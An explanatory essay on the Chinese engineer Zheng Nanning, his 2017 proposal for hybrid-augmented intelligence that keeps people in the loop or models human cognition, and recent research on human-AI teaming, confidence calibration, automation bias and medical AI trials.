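# Zheng Nanning's hybrid-augmented intelligence and his outlook on general AI

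## Who Zheng Nanning is and why his views matter

Zheng Nanning (郑南宁, born 1952) is a Chinese engineer who works on robots, driverless cars and computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images. He has spent nearly his whole career at Xi'an Jiaotong University in north-western China, where he is a professor and became president in 2003. His best-known idea is hybrid-augmented intelligence, his name for AI that either includes a person in its operation or has a built-in model of human cognition.

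On 25 April 2025, Zheng lectured on AI to the Politburo, the two dozen officials at the top of the Chinese Communist Party. According to a profile of Zheng in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Party staff choose such lecturers and help them prepare talks that suit the General Secretary, Xi Jinping. Outside analysts therefore now search Zheng's earlier work for clues to what China's leaders expect of AI.

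### Career

Zheng comes from Nanjing, according to China Vitae, a database of the careers of prominent people in China. He graduated in electrical engineering from Xi'an Jiaotong University in 1975, and the university dates his employment there from 3 October of that year. He received a master's degree in information and control engineering in 1981 and a doctorate in electrical engineering from Keio University in Japan in 1985. The degrees and their dates appear in the author biography at the end of *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles Part II* (2023), a survey by Chen, Zheng and colleagues. ChinaTalk's profile describes the Japanese doctorate as the only mildly surprising part of his record, because a foreign education has become something of a liability for Chinese academics who deal with the government, but notes that study in Japan was very common in his generation.

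Back in Xi'an, according to China Vitae, he was a lecturer and associate professor from 1985 to 1990, vice-dean of the electronics school until 1995, vice-president of the university from 1999 and president from 2003. China Vitae gives no end date for the presidency, but he had left the post by December 2014, when the state newspaper China Daily interviewed Wang Shuguo as president in *西安交大致力于创建世界一流大学* (2014) ("Xi'an Jiaotong aims to become a world-class university"). In 1999 Zheng became a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, the country's highest honorary body for engineers. He is also a fellow of the IEEE, the international association of electrical engineers, and the university's profile lists him as president of the Chinese Association of Automation.

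That profile lists his research areas as computer vision and pattern recognition (getting a machine to sort signals such as images into categories), cognitive computing, and the design of AI systems and the hardware that runs them. Zheng uses "cognitive computing" to mean software or hardware that imitates how the brain perceives, reasons and decides. The Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, which he directs, works on more practical topics: robot vision, driverless vehicles, collaboration between people and machines, and chips for processing images and video, according to Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *西安交通大学人工智能与机器人研究所* (2017), a short description of the institute. Much of this concerns machines that have to see and act in physical surroundings, rather than language models, the technology behind chatbots. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security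 and Emerging Technology (CSET) accordingly called Zheng an "old-school machine learning researcher" in DigiChina's *Forum*, in which the Stanford project on Chinese technology policy collected expert comments on the April 2025 session. The label fits his training better than his later interests. According to ChinaTalk, he has moved increasingly into robotics and industrial automation, and has promoted what he calls "intuitive intelligence", meant to let machines cope with an uncertain physical world.

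His ties to the state long predate 2025. He was chief scientist for information science in the 863 Programme, a state fund for advanced technology named for its launch date, March 1986. He also sat on the first expert committee advising the government on "informatization", the spread of computing through the economy and administration. He received a national grant for distinguished young scholars in 1995 and a young scientist award in 1996, and in 2000 his team was among the first "innovative research groups" that China's National Natural Science Foundation supported.

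He has also put much effort into teaching. ChinaTalk credits him with leading the creation of one of China's first experimental undergraduate majors in AI. In the autumn term of 2025, when he was past seventy, he headed the teaching group for an undergraduate course on the scientific understanding of AI, described in Xi'an Jiaotong University's *人工智能的科学理解* (2025). The neighbouring entry in the same list is for multi-agent systems and human–machine hybrid intelligence, so his best-known idea also seems to be on the curriculum.

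Zheng's public remarks on science policy are in line with the party's. In 2016 he urged the country to pursue basic research and practical applications together, "grabbing with both hands", and complained that pressure for results left researchers "like ants on a hot wok" and made them choose less ambitious projects. ChinaTalk reads such comments as closely attuned to Xi's approach. Zheng took this position well before he addressed the Politburo, but "both hands" is a stock party idiom that goes back to Deng Xiaoping, and a former university president in China has every reason to phrase his opinions in the official vocabulary. Agreement on slogans is therefore weak evidence of what he thinks or whom he has influenced. His technical work is more informative, because there he had to commit himself to particular designs.

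### General AI and superintelligence

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, describe it as a hypothesised state in which computers "reach (or even exceed) human skills at most or all tasks". The difference between "most" and "all" is important because a program could outdo people at nearly all desk work and still be unable to drive across a city or clear a table. Whether such a program counts as general depends on whether physical tasks are included, which matters to an engineer like Zheng, who builds cars and robots.

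There is no agreed threshold for AGI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of it as "a moment in time", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. The same article reports that researchers at Google DeepMind tried to be more precise in 2023 by proposing six levels for grading systems: "No AI", "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman". They separately classed systems as general or narrow, meaning confined to particular tasks, so a good chess program is superhuman but narrow.

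Superintelligence is AI that clearly surpasses the most able people in practically all intellectual work. On the DeepMind scale it would be both general and superhuman. Some Chinese executives speak freely of both AGI and superintelligence. Wu Yongming, the chief executive of the technology company Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI "is a certainty" and that the ultimate goal is ASI, artificial superintelligence. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) quotes his remarks in the original. They are easy to interpret because Wu used the English abbreviations, which official Chinese documents mostly don't use.

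### One Chinese term with two meanings

The Chinese phrase for general AI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means "general" in the sense of "for general use", without specifying a level of ability. The phrase can therefore mean either human-level AI or general-purpose AI, which handles many kinds of task, well or badly, as any chatbot does. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* made this point against readers who had taken the phrase as proof of a national AGI programme. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, interviewed in CSET's *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, also begin their list of misconceptions about China's pursuit of AGI with the Chinese term.

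After a meeting in April 2023, the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, an innovative ecosystem and the prevention of risks, and English-language reports translated the Chinese term differently. *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), used "general artificial intelligence systems" and identified this as the first time the official summary of a Politburo meeting had promoted the technology. Jiang and Feng's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, in the South China Morning Post, used "AGI". The ChinaTalk newsletter *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* used "AGI" in its headline but "general artificial intelligence" in its translation. A reader who saw only the abbreviation could easily conclude that the Politburo aimed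 to match the human mind, a reading the Chinese sentence allows but does not require.

Johnson, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, makes the fullest case for the strong reading. Johnson argues that since 2017 AGI has gone from a distant prospect to an explicit goal of Chinese policy, first in local schemes and then in national plans, and that the state pursues it while also spreading AI through the economy. Some of the evidence supports this well. In 2023 Beijing's city government published measures for "exploring new paths toward" *tongyong rengong zhineng* through robots and brain-inspired systems. The term probably doesn't mean general-purpose chatbots there, since those already existed.

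Other items on Johnson's list suggest the opposite. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a contest for innovative applications of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which drew more than 120 companies, and a similar event in Anhui province involved over 300 teams. Companies can only enter such a contest with technology that already exists. At a meeting in June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models". Here *tongyong* means the opposite of "specialised", and both kinds of model were already on sale. Johnson takes the meeting as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial strategy, but the wording doesn't support that. The starting date is also unclear, because Johnson quotes the full Chinese phrase from the State Council's 2017 plan for AI, then writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term by name.

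Knowing who is speaking helps only somewhat in telling whether the Chinese term means AGI or the weaker "general purpose AI". Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher who returned to China from the University of California, Los Angeles, directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The institute aims to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities, which sounds like AGI in the strong sense. Yet CSET's English version of one of his articles, *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, uses the weaker term. CSET's translator acknowledges in a note that either rendering is possible and chooses "general purpose AI".

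The same caution applies to Zheng. He and his co-authors choose the wording of his English publications, but when he speaks in Chinese, readers have to infer his meaning from context: whether he is describing a present tool or a future goal, what he contrasts it with, and which abilities he says it would have. The word *tongyong* in one of his talks is not, by itself, evidence that he expects machines to equal people.

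### Possibility, desirability and authority

Even with the term defined, asking what Zheng thinks of general AI involves three questions: whether it is possible, whether it is desirable, and who should have final authority over it. The answers are largely independent. A researcher may think human-level machines are feasible but wish that nobody would build them, or may welcome them as long as a person can always overrule them. Someone who thinks they are impossible can still insist on a human veto over a driverless car.

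Commentary on China tends to merge the three. Johnson, for example, writes that the party-state sees general intelligence as "both attainable and necessary". The phrase combines possibility and desirability, so readers can mistake evidence for one for evidence of the other. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute, writing in DigiChina's forum, argues against merging them in a different way, by assuming that China will not develop AGI because the party would never tolerate a superhuman intelligence it could not control. In her view, officials look tacitly supportive, provided that whatever ends up being called AGI is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms.

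Zheng's own remarks show why the separation is useful. From at least 2016, and as recently as 2021, he described AI as facing three major challenges. In ChinaTalk's summary, machines should "learn without teachers", that is, without people labelling the examples; perceive and understand the world as humans do; and acquire "self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their situations and behaviors". ChinaTalk judges that language models, which learn from vast quantities of unlabelled text, have arguably met the first. Putting something as startling as self-awareness on a research agenda suggests that Zheng does not rule it out in principle, although scientists also use "challenge" for things they never expect to see. Either way, he is talking about whether a self-aware machine is possible, and leaves open whether it would be a good thing to have.

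He has been more guarded about whether AI is desirable. He wants the technology but worries about how it will be used. He has called AI a double-edged sword, observed that people have used technology to hold back society and even to "cause disasters for humanity", and asked for help from philosophy, law and the humanities in dealing with its risks. He has also told fellow scientists neither to join in the hype nor to belittle real advances.

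One version of hybrid-augmented intelligence keeps a person in the system with the authority to change the result. One reason for this is that people catch machines' mistakes, but that reason weakens as machines improve. Another is that some decisions belong to people by right, however good the machines become. Much of what we can say about Zheng's attitude to machine autonomy depends on which reason he gives, and whether he gives the same one each time.

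### What there is to read

His scientific papers are the most detailed evidence of his views, but they are mostly joint work. The 2023 survey of autonomous driving, for example, has ten authors. Zheng put his name to these papers but may not have written a given sentence himself. His talks and comments to the press are more personal and much less precise. Slides survive from a 2023 lecture he gave on "Machine Behavior and Embodied Intelligence", which covered machine perception, robustness and coordination between people and AI. Embodied intelligence is AI that learns and acts through a body, such as a robot or a vehicle.

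The only source for the Politburo session is the readout, the official summary that the state news agency Xinhua published the next day. The English translation, CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), has one sentence about Zheng, which states that he gave an explanatory lecture and "put forth suggestions for work". It doesn't include the suggestions, and nearly all the rest summarizes Xi's speech. Neither the lecture's text nor its slides have been published, so any account of what Zheng told China's leaders about general AI is an inference from what he wrote and said elsewhere.

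## The 2017 proposal to keep people inside AI systems

Zheng set out his best-known idea at length in *Hybrid-augmented intelligence: collaboration and cognition* (2017), a survey article he wrote with eight co-authors. His university lists 373 citations for it in Scopus, a database of academic publications. Zheng and his co-authors begin with the long-term goal of making machines "learn and think like human beings", then assert that machines, however intelligent, cannot completely replace people. They conclude that AI should incorporate human abilities, and define two ways to do this.

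Definition 1 in the article covers systems that include a person. Human-in-the-loop hybrid-augmented intelligence, it runs in paraphrase, is an intelligent model that requires human interaction. A person is always part of the system and influences the outcome by giving a further judgment when the computer returns a result with low confidence. The authors add that such systems can take on problems that are hard to turn into a training task for machine learning. (Definition 2 covers machines with a built-in cognitive model.)

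Under the definition, the person is "always part of the system" but has a narrow job, which is to judge results that the machine marks as doubtful. The definition gives the person no particular say over other results.

### How the loop works

In the article's diagram, a computer trains a model on a set of examples, which may be small. The model makes a prediction for each new case, and the system computes a confidence score, which estimates how likely the prediction is to be right. The prediction stands if the score is high, but if the score is low or the system is behaving abnormally, a person confirms or corrects it. The person's answer then goes into the training data and the knowledge base, the system's store of facts and rules, so that the model should do better on similar cases.

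In the feedback step, the person teaches the system as well as checking it, so the system should need less help over time. Zheng and his co-authors want this, and write that human participation should shrink as far as possible so that computers do most of the work. This is compatible with Definition 1 as long as some doubtful cases always remain, but it shows that they wanted the system to use human help sparingly rather than maximise it.

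People correct only the cases that reach them, so the feedback also misses mistakes the machine makes with high confidence, and the system never learns from them. An operator can reduce the problem by having someone check a random sample of the confident answers too, though this takes more human work.

### A worked example

The gain comes from giving the person the cases the machine is unsure about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine has to sort 1,000 cases. It gives 800 of them a high confidence score and gets 98% of those right (784). It gives the other 200 a low score and gets 60% of those right (120), for a total of 904. A person who is right 90% of the time would get 900. If the machine keeps its 800 cases and the person takes the 200 doubtful ones, the total is 784 + 180 = 964. Errors fall from the machine's 96 to 36, and the person handles only a fifth of the cases.

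All of this gain comes from the confidence score. Suppose the machine is just as accurate overall but its scores carry no information, so the person in effect receives 200 random cases. The machine gets 90.4% of its 800 cases right, or about 723, and the person again gets 180. The total is about 903, which is no better than the machine alone.

The example also assumes that the person does as well on the doubtful cases as on the others, which often isn't true, because a blurred scan is hard for everyone. A person who gets 95% of the easy cases and 70% of the doubtful ones right still averages 90%, but the combination then gets only 924 cases right. If the person's accuracy on the doubtful cases drops to 60%, the gain is zero.

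Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, set out the general rule for handing over a case, assuming that all errors are equally costly. Write *x* for what the system knows about the case, *y* for the right answer and *h* for the person's answer. The system should hand over the case when

P(*h* = *y* | *x*) > max P(*y* | *x*).

The left side is the probability that the person is right about this case, and the right side is the probability that the best available machine answer is right. The 2017 loop uses only the right side, so it sends low-scoring cases to a person even if that person is likely to do worse than the machine.

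Estimating the left side is difficult. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the part of the system that assigns cases must be calibrated finely enough to identify where each partner is better. This becomes harder the more expert the person is, and impossible when the person relies on information the system can't observe. They give the example of what a doctor learns from caring for a patient for years. Such private knowledge is one of the best reasons to keep a person in the loop, so the rule is hardest to apply where the person can contribute most.

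### Whether machines know when they are likely to be wrong

A machine is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, so that answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The loop can work even if the machine is poorly calibrated. Suppose the machine in the example reported 99% confidence on the 800 good cases and 95% on the 200 doubtful ones. With a threshold of 90%, no case would reach the person, and the total would stay at 904. But the scores would still separate the good cases from the doubtful ones, so an engineer who compared them with past results could raise the threshold to 97% and bring the total to 964.

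A recent language model showed this combination of poor calibration and useful ranking, though in a much weaker form. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They excluded problems that had already been solved or had no clear true-or-false form, which left 87. The model's average forecast was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. Still, a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75%, and five of the other 70.

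The forecasts were made before the work began, which is harder than scoring a finished answer, and the model had selected the problems itself. The result is still relevant to keeping people in the loop, because the forecasts would have helped someone decide which problems to try first, but anyone who took them at face value would have expected about 54 solutions.

Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found language models overconfident on average, most of all on difficult tests, and underconfident on the easiest ones. This suggests that a system that refers cases to people when its confidence falls below a fixed threshold would keep too many hard cases and refer too many easy ones. A buyer cannot solve the problem by choosing the most accurate model. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 leading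 models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its confidence accordingly.

Some of this looks fixable. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a model's internal calculations contain a well-calibrated signal of its accuracy, but the confidence it states is almost unrelated to that signal. Reading the signal and steering the stated confidence towards it made calibration much better. So the information the loop needs may exist even when the model doesn't state it.

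The 2017 design also has to work on unfamiliar data, where a system can make errors its designers couldn't anticipate. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two ways of deciding which eye photographs to pass to an expert when screening for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. One method estimates the model's uncertainty, much as the 2017 loop does, and the other trains a model to decide when to hand over. Wundram and Baumgartner tested both on familiar and unfamiliar images and judged uncertainty estimates a promising choice. This gives some support to Zheng's older, simpler design over the more elaborate alternative.

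### Medicine and public security

Zheng and his co-authors argue that medical knowledge is vast, always changing and drawn largely from experience, that no set of rules can cover every disease, and that mistakes are intolerable. The computer therefore stores and searches the records and medical knowledge and proposes a diagnosis. The doctor makes the final diagnosis, even when the computer's confidence is high, and decides how to treat the patient. This gives the doctor more to do than the general loop would.

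In public security, the machine searches large volumes of data, including surveillance video, for anomalies. Whether an event is abnormal depends on the circumstances. A running crowd, for example, may be fleeing an attack or catching a train. A human operator decides whether an alarm is real and what to do about it. A doctor can examine a patient whom the computer classifies as healthy, but an operator responsible for thousands of cameras sees little beyond what the software selects. Mistakes are also harder to discover than in medicine, where later tests often reveal a wrong diagnosis. Nobody may ever learn that an operator dismissed a real threat or that the software missed one. The people in the video take no part in these decisions about them.

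The 2017 proposal lists other applications, including shared driving. Most of the good evidence has since come from medicine, where hospital systems now exist that closely resemble the 2017 diagram. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes CoDoC, in which one AI model interprets a medical image and another uses the first model's confidence score to decide whether to rely on that reading or give the case to a clinician. In a related system by Strong and colleagues, a language model that hands over an uncertain case also writes a short guide to the main reasons for and against the diagnosis. Outside medicine, Nalisnick and colleagues point to online content moderation, where software usually detects obviously prohibited posts and people decide the ambiguous ones.

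The largest test of a similar idea is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 105,934 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, software sent images with a low or intermediate risk score to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and helped the radiologists read them. Unlike in the 2017 loop, the software sorted images by cancer risk rather than by how uncertain its answer was, and at least one person looked at every image.

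In the MASAI trial, screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, according to *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Cancers that surfaced between screenings, which screening had probably missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. MASAI therefore achieved the better results with less human work that Zheng and his co-authors hoped for. The trial didn't test whether the radiologists were still necessary, because no group was screened by AI alone.

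Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, compared one radiologist with AI, and AI alone, against two radiologists. According to a 2026 review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (uncertainty range 1.00 to 1.09), and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. The radiologist with AI did slightly better than AI alone, but the ranges overlap. Some narrow tasks are already done without a specialist. Sánchez describes a trial in which a system checked 900 diabetic patients for eye disease, with no specialist reviewing its results, and met the targets agreed in advance with the American regulator.

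### Whether the pair beats either partner alone

*Human–Machine Hybrid Augmented Intelligence*, a later chapter from Zheng's university and Zhejiang University, claims that the human–machine system "is stronger than human or machine alone". Researchers have tested both this claim and the much weaker one that AI helps people.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured a person alone, an AI system alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. They expressed differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*, to combine experiments with different scales. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners working alone (*g* = −0.23).

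The effect depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments shows this in two tasks with the same kind of interface and equally accurate AI. In sorting photographs of birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

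Most of the AI in those experiments was of an older kind. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using AI agents to do the searching and data extraction. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combinations again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The difference from the earlier figure is within the margin of error, so the results don't establish that the loss has grown, but better AI has evidently not removed it.

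In two medical trials, doctors working with AI also did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Sánchez reports that in a trial of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues tested AI as a source of first opinions and of second opinions. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both approaches improved on conventional resources, but the collaboration was not clearly better than the AI alone.

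These findings do not refute the 2017 loop. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the machine's advice and then made the final decision on every case, whereas in the loop the machine settles most cases alone and people see only the rest. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each partner in advance. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22) but far too uncertain to rely on. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was also associated with better results, but the comparison was exploratory and the experiments may have differed in other ways. The findings are therefore strong evidence against the general claim that the pair is stronger, but much weaker evidence against a loop that divides the cases well. They also suggest that as machines improve, catching their mistakes becomes a weaker reason to keep people involved.

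### Automation bias

One explanation for the disappointing combinations is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own better judgment. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured it in 46 dermatology physicians, who made 736 decisions. Each physician answered a question, saw the answer and sources given by an AI system called CORA, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

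The published counts imply that CORA's own answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians did worse with CORA than CORA did alone. In 692 decisions, or 94%, at least one of the physician and CORA was right at the outset. They made different mistakes, as Zheng's proposal requires, but the physicians achieved only about half of the possible improvement because they couldn't reliably tell which answer to keep.

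Sources made it harder for physicians to reject CORA's wrong answers. When physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of CORA's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. The numbers are small, but the difference is too large to dismiss, and it matters for designs that try to help people by giving reasons with each case.

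Automation bias isn't always so strong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw AI advice. They switched sides to follow the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments, though more often from right to wrong (38) than from wrong to right (29). Time pressure didn't change the rate of harmful switches, about 7%, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. People in both this study and the CORA study gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, so that precaution is evidently not enough. Training may not be enough either. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical AI, cites a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which misleading AI output made clinicians less accurate even after they had taken a course in AI literacy.

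The 2017 loop warns people that the machine is unsure about the cases it hands them, but the warning can itself affect their judgment. According to *OmniMed-Jev*, Jabbour and colleagues found in 2025 that clinicians who learned that a model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. This finding is the most direct challenge to the worked example's assumption that people are as accurate on cases the machine passes over as on any others. If the handover makes people less accurate, the figure of 964 is too high.

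People may also lose the skill that the loop depends on. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than randomised groups, so something else may have caused the fall. The possible loss of skill is still a concern for a design that aims to reduce human participation as far as possible, because people get less practice and are left with the hardest cases.

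### The Dutch-led agenda of 2020

Three years after Zheng's proposal, a group of researchers mostly at Dutch universities proposed something with nearly the same name. In *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020) define hybrid intelligence as a combination of human and machine intelligence that augments people instead of replacing them and reaches goals that neither could reach alone. Like Zheng, they want human experts in the loop, because users may overestimate what a narrow system can do and use it for tasks at which it is incompetent.

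Akata and colleagues give the person a larger part, however. Their agenda sets four challenges, which are to make AI collaborative, adaptive, responsible and explainable. On collaboration, they say they want to go beyond established human-in-the-loop machine learning to "reciprocity between human and computer agents". A machine would need some model of what its human partner believes and intends, so that it could offer help unasked or challenge a biased judgment. In the 2017 loop, the machine has to estimate only how uncertain its own answer is. The Dutch-led group also includes ethical, legal and social considerations in its requirements for hybrid intelligence, while Definition 1 concerns only how the system reaches a result.

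Zheng's loop and the partner that Akata and colleagues describe differ most clearly in what would count as success. If Zheng's loop worked perfectly, its machine would learn from each correction people made and need their help less and less. A perfect partner might talk to people more, because it is meant to improve their thinking as well as get the answer right. It would also be much harder to build, and a hospital short of radiologists may reasonably prefer the system that takes less of their time.

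## Machine intuition and the brain-inspired design

The other half of the 2017 proposal concerns systems that don't need a person. Definition 2 in *Hybrid-augmented intelligence* bases them on cognitive computing, which imitates the brain in software or hardware. Zheng and his co-authors want these systems to contain more accurate models of how people sense and respond to the world. They particularly want causal models, intuitive reasoning and associative memory.

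The human part of this "hybrid" is therefore a model of human thinking instead of a person, and the finished machine may run unattended. Making a robot imitate human reasoning, however well, does not give anyone the power to stop it. People who equate hybrid-augmented intelligence with human control are considering only Definition 1.

Definition 2 also leaves open how closely the machine must resemble the brain. A machine could do what the brain does, such as predicting that a cup will fall, by a completely different mechanism, or it could copy the brain's mechanism, with separate parts for functions such as memory and attention. Nearly every capable AI system fits the definition if the same function is enough, but hardly any does if the mechanism has to match. Zheng and his co-authors lean towards copying the mechanism, since they propose specific parts and cite brain research to support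 them.

### The six components

Their framework has six linked components: perception, attention, understanding, verifying, planning and evaluating. For example, a kitchen robot might have to fetch a blue mug from a crowded shelf. Its camera picks up shapes and colours (perception), and it concentrates on the blue ones (attention). It concludes that one of them is a mug standing behind a glass (understanding), then moves its camera to check that it isn't a bowl (verifying). It works out how to reach around the glass (planning), and afterwards checks whether it has the mug and the glass is still upright (evaluating).

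The system can start with any component and go through them repeatedly. The plan to fetch a mug directs the robot's attention to the shelf. Psychologists call this top-down attention. If something crashed behind the robot, the process would start with perception, and the noise would then draw the robot's attention.

The robot collects more evidence for itself at the point where the loop in Definition 1 would ask a person. The two definitions are compatible, since a robot could look again and then ask for help if it is still unsure. But as the robot gets better at verifying, it needs to ask less often, so success with Definition 2 shrinks the human role in Definition 1.

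### Cognitive maps and causal models

A cognitive map is an internal model of the surroundings, including objects, distances, causes and likely changes. Zheng and his co-authors cite the psychologist Edward Tolman, who introduced the term in 1948. Tolman argued that rats learn the layout of a maze, not just a series of turns, so they can find another way when their usual path is blocked. The map in the 2017 proposal contains more than a layout. For example, someone crossing their living room in the dark knows where the table is, but also that last night's guests may have moved the chairs and that a vase will probably break if knocked over.

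Such predictions require causal models. A physical causal model covers what objects do, such as a stack of books collapsing when someone pulls out the bottom one. People apply this knowledge even to still pictures, and the article cites a brain-imaging study in which photographs that implied motion activated areas that process movement. A social causal model covers what people do and why. A man patting his pockets at his front door is probably looking for his keys, so he is likely to stay there for a while. The article also cites experiments on how infants interpret the actions of self-moving objects, which suggest that this understanding starts early.

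Causes matter to a machine that acts because correlations can mislead it. People carry umbrellas when it rains, so a system that has only watched the street can predict rain from umbrellas. Handing out umbrellas won't make it rain, though. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where *do* marks something that one brings about rather than observes,

P(rain | umbrellas) > P(rain), but P(rain | *do*(umbrellas)) = P(rain).

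A weather forecaster needs only the left-hand relation. A robot choosing between actions needs to know what would happen if it took each one.

A causal model can take the form of a graph. In *CCRV-Bench* (2026), a test for AI models that process both images and text, the points of the graph are visible objects, and an arrow connects two of them if the image contains physical evidence that one affects the other. Some questions give an object's state, such as hanging or bent, and require the model to infer what must have led to it.

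Engineers can write such graphs by hand or have a machine learn them. Zheng and his co-authors cite a 2016 article by Amy Fire and Song-Chun Zhu on learning causes from video. Designers who build in a causal model therefore don't have to write down every cause. They can supply the model's general form and let the machine fill in the details from experience.

### Memory and the evolution of knowledge

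An ordinary computer finds a stored item by its address, whereas associative memory finds it by its content, so a few notes can bring back a whole song. The physicist John Hopfield described a simple version in 1982. For example, a network of four units can store the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1) by recording whether each pair of units agrees or disagrees. If the network is then given a damaged copy, (+1, +1, −1, +1), it can use these relations to repair it. In the stored pattern, the fourth unit disagrees with the first two and agrees with the third. All three relations call for −1, so the fourth unit changes and the network recovers the original. The other units stay as they are because two of the three relations affecting each one support its present value.

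Knowledge evolution means that a system revises what it knows as it gains experience. A delivery robot that finds an office closed on a Monday may only need to remember the exception. After five closed Mondays, it should change its general schedule without forgetting what it knows about the other offices. Neural networks, which learn by adjusting numerical weights, are prone to such forgetting because the same weights store many things at once. The 2017 article cites a theory that the brain avoids this problem with two learning systems. The hippocampus quickly records single events, while the neocortex slowly extracts what they have in common.

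Others have taken up this part of the programme. In *Machine Memory Intelligence* (2025), Qinghua Zheng (not Zheng Nanning), Huan Liu and colleagues propose building machines around associative representation and continual learning to overcome the limits of large models. They hope for a leap from "weak to strong AI". *Neural Brain* (2025), a proposal for robots and other embodied systems, is also close to the 2017 framework. The proposed system combines neural networks for perception with a separate module for explicit logic, and keeps updating its internal models from what it senses, as the hippocampus and the front of the brain appear to do together.

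### Intuitive reasoning

Intuitive reasoning is fast judgment from experience that narrows a search before any step-by-step reasoning. Zheng and his co-authors treat it as the key to problems with too many possibilities to examine. They divide it into three processes, which they take from the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Janet Davidson. Selective encoding separates relevant information from irrelevant. Selective combination joins pieces of information that seemed unconnected, and selective comparison relates new information to old.

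A mechanic uses all three on a car that squeals on cold mornings. She ignores the dented door and the broken radio, but notices that the noise fades after a minute and that the headlights are dim (selective encoding). One fault could explain both the noise and the headlights (selective combination), and she repaired a car like this last winter (selective comparison). She therefore starts by checking for a loose belt on the alternator, which supplies the car's electricity, though she may be wrong.

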